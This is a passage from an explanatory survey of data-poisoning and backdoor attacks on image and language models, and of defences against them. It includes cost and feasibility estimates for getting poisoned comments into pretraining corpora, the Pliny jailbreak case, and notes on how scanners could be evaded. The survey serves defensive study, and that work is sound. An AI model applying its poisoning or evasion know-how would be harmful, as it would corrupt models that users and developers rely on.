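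Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets in 2022. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains that held at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, control of 0.01% would have cost no more than $60. Older lists generally had more expired domains, but one new dataset was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

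To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack targeted single pictures and used no trigger, and a model trained on the altered data misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way, and found only a domain dealer serving advertisements.

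Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies a page before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot. The software went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular one. From records of past edits and snapshots, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with good timing could get changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they don't expect anyone to achieve these percentages, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks those who abuse it.

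The makers of six image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each picture, and the most popular download program can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, because websites had resized or otherwise changed the rest. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

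Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia either hold back each snapshot while editors review it or capture the articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from an edit made at an arbitrary time. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Both attacks change existing items instead of adding new ones, so neither is strictly data injection. The buyer of a domain replaces a picture already on the list, and a Wikipedia editor changes an article that the snapshot would have included anyway. The attacks also reach only a small part of the text that language models train on. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their pretraining data, stores the text itself, so a site's new owner cannot change the copies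 already in it. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied public comments, which outsiders can add to ordinary web pages. Their attacker has no access to the developer's data and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl for comments and, in the stored copies, replaced them with invented questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through text-extraction and filtering steps from the open software behind Dolma 3. The table applies their measured rates to a million pages.

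| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages. The probability that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends with the attacker's text in the corpus is therefore

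0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters would have removed most of the rejected pages even without the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. The software scores each page as a whole, so a short comment has little effect on a long article's score. The language filter was used to produce an English corpus, so a developer of a multilingual model would keep many of the pages it removed.

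Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to affect that many documents. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, puts a monthly Common Crawl release at roughly 2 billion pages. If 3.4% of those pages had comments, that would be about 68 million pages.

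### From 190,000 pages to 250 documents

A more realistic attacker would aim for a fixed number of documents. Graf and colleagues use 250, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The number of pages to try is then

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

They consider this feasible for someone who automates the work. The figure overstates the number of comments needed, because it counts pages drawn at random, and nearly 97% of those have no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would have to place about 6,300 comments to get 250 successes (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

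Other simplifications favour the attacker. To avoid harming people, the researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters or moderators would delete before the crawler arrived. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that let people comment without an account. The researchers also based their estimate on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and assumed that the crawler would return to each one after the attacker commented. Companies that use their own crawlers and filters may keep more or less than this software does.

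The figure of 250 documents is a bigger problem. The documents in that experiment contained 420,000 tokens in total. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 12,500. Nobody has directly tested whether the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents. If it does, the attacker would need 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try more than six million random pages.

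Graf and colleagues' comments were fluent, whereas a page with hundreds of tokens of gibberish might not pass the same filters.

Gibberish would almost certainly not survive if the developer had a language model rewrite the text, but other kinds of poison might. Graf and colleagues tested this on 257 to 310 pages for each kind of poison. Gibberish survived on 1.2% of the pages, and claims that one brand is better than another survived on 65.3%. When the poison paired a trigger string with a harmful answer, the content of the answer survived on 70.0% of the pages, but the string survived on only 6.7%. A model can still learn something harmful from a page that has lost the trigger, but it can't learn the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

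### Why advertisements don't work

Text in advertisements is unlikely to reach a training corpus through Common Crawl, although anyone can pay to advertise on thousands of websites. Common Crawl stores each page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, and advertising networks fill their slots only when those scripts run. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages. About 93% were empty, and none contained a text advertisement.

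They also loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. About three quarters of the slots contained a separate embedded page, whose text doesn't become part of the page around it. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either the advertising network's own suggested links or stray program code. The researchers included only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

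### Planted brand preferences

To test whether such comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short texts that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. Zhang and colleagues had earlier planted the same kind of preferences, without a trigger.

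The test again compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, one favouring the attacker's brand and the same one with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the attacker's version got the higher probability from the poisoned model than from an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
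|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model with 0.1% poison preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. At this poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift toward the brand, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became more persistent as models grew. These experiments can't show why the results differ, because Hu and colleagues used a trigger and larger models, and measured what the models wrote.

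At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning grew with model size, but so did the amount of poison. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the poison came to 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At 50 tokens per comment, that is about 500 comments for the smallest and 10,000 for the largest. By the estimate above, an attacker would have to try about eight million random pages to get 10,000 comments into a corpus. With that much poison, the fine-tuned model shifted by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, since there were only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands.

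The figures in the table come from texts laid out as chats between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried the texts without speaker labels, the most natural-looking version. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, these shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning but had no measurable effect afterwards (−0.3 points).

### Training data or live search

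A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering. Reports of poisoning outside the laboratory often confuse the two. A page found by search does not change the model's weights, and its influence ends when the search no longer returns it.

How quickly a chatbot repeats a fabricated claim can show whether the claim came from training data or live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Despite the article's title, they almost certainly found the ranking through live search, because developers don't collect new data, train a model on it and release the model within a day. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to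 Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers put information about an invented disease online and chatbots described it as real. Those answers could have come from either source.

A case counts as a backdoor attack of the kind described so far only if there is evidence that someone intended to influence a model, that the text entered a training corpus, that the model changed as a result, and that the change depends on a trigger.

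### The Pravda network

Pravda is a group of pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation. The sites have no search function, scroll badly, contain obvious mistranslations and seem to have few human readers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers infer from this that the network's real audience is web crawlers. Search engines also use crawlers, so this indirect evidence does not show that the network is aiming at training data in particular.

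Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training data, had stored about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab. Developers filter such archives before training, but filters don't reliably remove propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in the FineWeb corpora, which are filtered collections of web text. If a developer's filters kept only one Pravda page in a hundred, about 400 would remain. Some developers take extra steps. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training pipeline that removes Russian state propaganda.

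The effect on models is much less clear. To test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles, DFRLab wanted to give it the opening of an article and check whether it produced the rest. They chose Llama 3.1 405B because this test works best on a large model without chatbot training. Its training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they could test only older propaganda.

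The model completed a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian site, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a model does not necessarily learn a text that is in the archive. However, failure to recite an article is weak evidence that it was missing from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it. The model may also have learned the RT article from copies outside Common Crawl. And a model that can recite a false article will not necessarily repeat its claims when answering a question.

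A network of websites distributes Chinese state media, but its pages load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl stored the pages without the articles. Advertisements fail to reach the corpus for the same reason. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on scripts, and the model could reproduce one of them almost verbatim.

Most claims about Pravda's effect come from tests of finished chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of answers (21 of 416) supported a false claim. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them in two cities. The audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety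 filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to call it disinformation.

Thirty-four of the 416 answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot. Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions on topics that reliable media had published little about. The audit's explanation is therefore "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except propaganda, rather than deliberate manipulation of the models.

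This explains the citations well, since they came from live search, but it is less informative about training. A model that had learned a claim from its training data could repeat it without citing anything, and would be most likely to do so on obscure topics, where few other texts contradicted the claim. The low rate of false answers is better evidence that the network had little effect of any kind, though the sample of questions was small. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, now describes the tactic as getting content into what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which fits search at least as well as training.

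Nobody has reported a trigger in the Pravda articles. The network repeats claims that it wants everyone to hear, so it has no obvious use for a behaviour that only certain inputs activate. If its articles influence a model through training, the result would resemble the planted brand preferences.

### Public campaigns to spoil training data

The organisers of some newer campaigns state their intent openly. In January 2026, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a project to make AI companies' crawlers collect data that would damage the companies' models. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to another publication, reports that its members work for major American AI companies. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, also founded that January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement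 wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people with a range of motives, including artists who want to stop companies from training on their work. Some of them use Nightshade, a program that subtly alters pictures before they are posted so that models have trouble learning from them.

None of these reports measures how much of the material has entered a corpus or whether it has made any model worse. TechRadar notes that companies filter and review their data before training. The Reddit campaign's best-known success was getting the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. Such summaries draw on pages found by the search, so this is another case of retrieval.

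The campaigns mostly aim to make models less reliable in general, as the 2008 attack on spam filters did. This is harder than planting a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues point out that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data, whereas a small amount of poison designed for one purpose can succeed. A campaign could switch to that kind of poison, but its members would have to repeat the same trigger and behaviour, and developers would learn what to look for from a public call to do so.

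### A jailbreak collection on GitHub

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes the case that most resembles a real backdoor. Pliny, a pseudonymous author, writes jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. Pliny had published a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's work, apparently without access to the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that the model had trained on the collection and called this a real-world case of data poisoning.

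Pliny's collection was plausibly in the training data, since developers collect a lot of text from GitHub. But Figueroa and Pliny inferred this from the model's answers and had no access to the data. The model could also have learned about Pliny from social media or news articles. They also do not show that Pliny published the collection to influence later models, rather than for people to use.

The evidence of an effect is even weaker. The prompt mentioned a name but also asked the model to free itself from its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, which needs no poisoned training data. Figueroa and Pliny report no test of the same request without the name or with an invented one. If the model had refused those versions, the name would look like a trigger. Even then, only a comparison with a model trained without the collection could show that the collection was the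 cause.

Later accounts have made the case sound more certain. Lakera, which sells AI security software, presents it as an established incident in which prompts hidden in code comments poisoned the model, but the original post mentions hiding instructions in code only as something an attacker could do. Lakera also lists an incident that involved no poisoned training data, in which a model's search tool found text that Pliny had planted on the web. In another, the chatbot Grok 4 dropped its restrictions in response to Pliny's name, and Lakera calls training on social-media posts only the "likely cause".

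## Finding injected samples and limiting their effect

A developer can act against injected samples before, during or after training. Before training, the developer has to find or neutralise a few samples in a large collection. After training, the developer has only one model to examine, but the backdoor may be hard to find or remove.

### Records and limits on contributors

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organisations that train or run AI systems. It advises them to keep a provenance record, a log of where data came from and how it has changed, and to protect the log against tampering. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed, and digital signatures, which show who approved a change.

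Hashes and source records work best against someone who edits existing data. For example, a hash would expose a picture swapped at an expired web address. But it can't show that a text was free of poison when the developer collected it. If an attacker posts a poisoned comment before the crawler arrives, the record will accurately list the page and date, and nothing will look wrong. The record becomes useful once a developer finds one poison sample, because they can then look up its source, remove everything else that came from there, and check which models trained on that data.

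Limiting how much each person can contribute makes an attack harder. Rando and Tramèr's attack on a chatbot needed 5% of all human ratings, so if no annotator could supply more than 1%, at least five annotators would have to work together. Limiting how much text comes from each website does little against comments spread over thousands of sites, but a developer could leave out comment sections when extracting the text.

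Removing duplicates helps if the attacker copied the same sample many times, as Wallace and colleagues did. But a language model can easily reword one message in thousands of ways, and software that compares whole pages may miss a comment repeated under different articles.

### Filters and rare poison

Filters for odd text catch only some triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that handle both text and images, tested several ready-made scanners on 100 prompts for each kind of trigger. Only a gibberish detector was of any use, flagging 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters. Other filters look for suspect labels, for instance by ranking samples by their loss, but they are of little use against poisoned samples with correct labels.

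Even an accurate filter has trouble when poison is rare. Suppose that a corpus contains one billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and that a filter catches all the poison but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. The number of clean documents it flags is

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is then poison. Reading all the flagged documents would be impractical, since at one minute each it would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A developer might instead delete them all and accept losing 0.1% of the corpus, unless the filter mostly flagged one valuable kind of text. The same filter is much more useful in fine-tuning, because in a set of 52,000 examples it would flag only about 52 clean ones, which someone could read in an hour.

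Real filters also miss some poisoned documents. Since Souly and colleagues' models did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, a filter that removed 60% of 250, leaving 100, might be good enough. But an attacker who expected this could try to get 625 poisoned documents into the data before filtering, so that 250 would remain.

### Spectral signatures

Poison images that look normal to a person can still stand out inside a trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find them. A network that has learned a backdoor reacts strongly to the trigger, because the trigger is a good clue to the label. In the later layers, poison images labelled "bird" therefore form a separate group from the real birds. The method has six steps:

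1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every training image with a given label, record its representation r, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for it.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label, r̄.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((r − r̄) · v)², the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
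6. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on the rest.

The developer has to guess the largest number of poison images a label might have. The method removes 1.5 times that number, so it also discards some clean images.

The direction v points towards the poison if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of poison among the images with one label, d the distance between the average clean and the average poison representation, and σ² the largest variance within either group in any direction. The gap between the groups adds this much variance along the line that joins them:

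ε(1 − ε)d²

If ε is 5% and d is 11σ, the gap adds about 5.7σ², far more than the ordinary variation. If ε is 0.1% at the same distance, the gap adds only 0.12σ², and v will probably follow some ordinary difference between birds, such as whether they are flying. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups reliably if d² is at least 6σ²/ε. That requires a distance of 11σ when ε is 5% and 77σ when ε is 0.1%, though the method can also work at shorter distances.

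Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, each with a small mark such as one coloured pixel. The main results cover eight attacks, which succeeded between 74% and almost 100% of the time. When 500 poison images were added, filtering left at most seven. In the worst case with 250, it left 57, but retraining without the filtered images cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. In all eight attacks, the retrained network gave marked images the attacker's label about as often as a clean network did, and it was just as accurate on ordinary images. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, which fits the failure of Chen and colleagues' check on average pixel values.

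The method assumes that the poison under one label is a minority and that, as a group, it differs from the clean samples in the network's internal representations. Tran and colleagues tested only mislabelled images. Correctly labelled poison has real features of its class, so it may lie closer to the clean samples. Poison that does not contain the trigger may have no common feature. If half of a class is poison, the scores cannot identify which half to remove. Pretraining text has no classes within which to compare samples. Developers of defences still use the method where its assumptions seem reasonable, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) does.

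### Rewriting every sample

A developer can also change every sample instead of looking for the poisoned ones. Halloran and Bhatt propose using a language model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite each fine-tuning example before training. A program first finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless examples. The model receives these texts, the sample and an instruction to remove anything harmful, and its output replaces the sample. The aim is to remove the trigger, the harmful answer, or at least the link between them.

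Halloran and Bhatt tested five attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All the attacks used fixed words or phrases as triggers and were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Some needed only one trigger, while another needed several to appear together. The table compares rewriting with other defences.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
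| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% |
| Simple paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
| CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave more consistently | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens in answers | While the model answers | 49.0% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | After training | 71.5% |

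After rewriting, the attack's success rate still ranged from 16.5% for one model to 44.6% for another. But the test was severe, because 400 of the 800 training samples were poison. A rewriter that neutralised nine out of ten would still leave 40. Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison without a trigger, which made up 2% of 5,000 samples. Rewriting reduced the share of harmful requests that the four trained models complied with from 57–76% to 26–35%, but two of them had complied with less than 3% before the attack.

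Rewriting is fast. It took about 1.1 minutes, and the total time for rewriting, training and testing rose by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. At that speed, one graphics processor would need about 2.7 years to rewrite a billion equally short texts. That is feasible for a company with thousands of processors, though web pages are usually longer. To check whether rewriting damages useful data, Halloran and Bhatt trained the models on rewritten versions of a clean instruction dataset. Average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 points. These tests cover general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so they would reveal little about whether the rewriter had dropped details from individual samples.

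Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the harmless examples make a harmless output more likely. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the rewriter treats a text as harmless:

odds with the examples = odds without them × P(examples | harmless) / P(examples | harmful)

The proof assumes that the fraction is greater than 1 because the examples come from a harmless collection, and the result follows from that assumption. It compares two ways of rewriting but doesn't guarantee that either will remove a trigger.

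All the poisoned samples in these experiments contained harmful content for the rewriter to remove. A good rewriter might keep poison written as ordinary technical prose that links a file path to a command, because it may look like useful information.

### A vote among separate models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit how much each sample can affect the result, whatever the sample contains. They divide the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and let the k classifiers vote on every input. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content. For images, their hash function uses the sum of the pixel values.

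An injected sample therefore enters only one part and can change only one classifier's vote. If the developer instead assigned samples to the parts in rotation, one extra sample near the beginning would shift all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

Suppose that 190 classifiers vote for "dog" and 40 for "cat", the second most popular answer. The best an attacker can do with one sample is turn a "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which reduces the lead of 150 by two. After 75 insertions, each label has 115 votes. A fixed rule breaks ties. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers, and b is 1 if the rule favours the second and 0 if it favours the first, the number of insertions that cannot change the answer is

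(n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2, rounded down

This gives 75 if ties go to "dog" and 74 if they go to "cat". Editing an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so the same vote withstands only 37 edits.

The developer does not need a clean dataset to use this guarantee. It also covers removing samples, so a dataset with at most 74 injected samples gives the same answer as it would without them. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also holds for an input with a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

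The number of insertions the ensemble can withstand varies by input. The table gives the number it withstood on at least half of the test images while also classifying those images correctly.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
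| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The guarantee is strong for digits because a classifier can learn something useful from 20 to 50 examples. Photographs are harder. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier trains on 1,000 images and is only 56% accurate alone. Voting raises accuracy to 70%, but Tran and colleagues' single network reached about 93%. With more parts, each classifier learns less, and the votes are more divided. The guarantee of nine insertions is also below the 20 images in Yang and colleagues' attack, although it is only a minimum and real attacks may need more.

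A defense that takes a vote among k classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, can withstand at most k/2 inserted samples, even if all the classifiers agree. To withstand 250 documents, a developer would need about 500 language models. If the developer divided the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, each model would get 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which could not do the work of a modern assistant. Votes are also difficult to count when every model writes a different text.

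Training many models does not necessarily take more computing than training one, because each model trains on less data. Wang and Feizi also made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. But every input has to go through all 16, so classifying 50,000 images took up to 119 seconds instead of 15.

Later methods improve the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each sample to train several classifiers in a controlled way. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, there may be little more to gain, because this kind of voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the classifiers learn as much as possible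 from each sample.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Someone who has only the finished model can try to work out what would activate a backdoor. Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for a small pattern that makes the network give that label to almost any image. The candidate pattern Δ goes on an image x through a mask m, which is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere:

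x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search reduces both the network's error in producing the chosen label and the size of the mask. Most labels require a large pattern, because it has to hide whatever is in the picture. A backdoor's target label needs a much smaller pattern, because the network has learned to produce that label when the trigger is present.

Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 10, 58, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 9.6. The smallest mask is 59 pixels below the median, or 6.1 of these units, which is above the usual limit of 2. The label that needs only 10 pixels is therefore suspicious, and its pattern is a guess at the trigger.

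This method assumes that the trigger is small and fixed and that few labels have a backdoor. A pattern blended faintly over the whole picture would need a large mask. Raj and colleagues applied a similar idea to real hats and glasses, but their search also found accessories that fooled clean networks.

Text is harder to search because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token phrases, and a language model has no short list of labels to go through. The tester also may not know what a harmful response would look like. Searching instead for any phrase that strongly changes the output would produce many false positives, because an ordinary request to answer in Spanish changes the output as thoroughly as a trigger does.

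### Scanners for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft presented a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to reproduce some of its training data. According to Microsoft (2026), a backdoored model that receives only the markers of its chat format often outputs pieces of the injected samples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these pieces, tests short strings from them and ranks the strings as possible triggers. A string is suspicious if the model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or if it makes the output unusually predictable.

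A backdoored model usually responds to incomplete or slightly wrong triggers too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted ones set off a backdoor. These responses may not be a reliable clue after further training, because Souly and colleagues' model stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger after training on clean text, while most of the backdoor remained.

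Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On backdoors that produced varied insecure code, Matsuoka's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

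The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model offered only through a company's online service. It also works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. Microsoft tested it in controlled experiments, on backdoors planted through several kinds of fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus may leave much less for the model to reproduce, and a company name in an ordinary file path may not draw attention the way a strange string does.

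Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of its base model and calculates how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so raw scores alone are misleading. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, this token was part of the trigger.

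An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by adding a penalty to the training loss that kept the trigger's score low. Someone who only contributes data cannot change the training loss. But the comparison with the base model is less effective if the poison was in the pretraining data, because the base model then has the backdoor too, and subtracting its weights removes much of the evidence.

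Other scanners find only phrases related to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. When the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, so a person would still have to work out the trigger from them.

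A developer can also watch for the backdoor while the model is running. Anthropic trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models to predict when the models were about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. The probes gave inputs that led to misbehaviour a higher score than normal inputs more than 99% of the time. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite a 2025 study that found such detection brittle and highly dependent on the poisoning rate.

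Most of these methods work best if the trigger is a particular string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several trigger words appear in different parts of a prompt, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes others triggered by a writing style or sentence structure. A scanner that tests one short string at a time would probably miss both.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor learned from examples may be easier to find, because ordinary training has to be able to produce it.

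### Clean fine-tuning as a repair

The simplest repair is to train the model further on data the developer trusts. This would hardly work for the logistic classifier from the first section, because only a penalty on large weights would reduce the trigger's weight w. With a step size of 0.00001 and a penalty of 0.1, which are plausible settings for fine-tuning, each step shrinks w by one part in a million. A triggered input has a 50% chance of getting the target label when w is 4, and reducing w from 7 to 4 would take about 560,000 steps.

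Fine-tuning on clean data for 3,000 steps removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' models, probably because a language model processes the trigger with weights it also uses for ordinary text. This works best when the clean examples show the opposite of the backdoor's target behaviour. But a developer who does not know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains, and Sanderson and colleagues reactivated a backdoor that seemed to be gone.

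Matsuoka concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably repair a backdoored model, but cites better results for targeted latent adversarial training, in which the developer alters the model's internal activity to push it towards an unwanted behaviour and trains it to behave well anyway. The developer does not need to know the trigger, but does need to know which behaviour to prevent.

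Defenders can also plant several harmless backdoors with known triggers and then train them out, hoping that this removes the unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* takes a related approach that relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. If a backdoor remains, strict limits on an agent's permissions can reduce the damage.

### Research priorities

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which describes itself as a rough research note, considers a more extreme danger. An insider, a foreign state or an AI system might poison a model's training so that it secretly works for someone's interests, perhaps only after receiving a password. The note expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts. It divides research according to how well a company protects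 itself:

| Plan | The company's protection | Suggested share of additional research |
|---|---|---|
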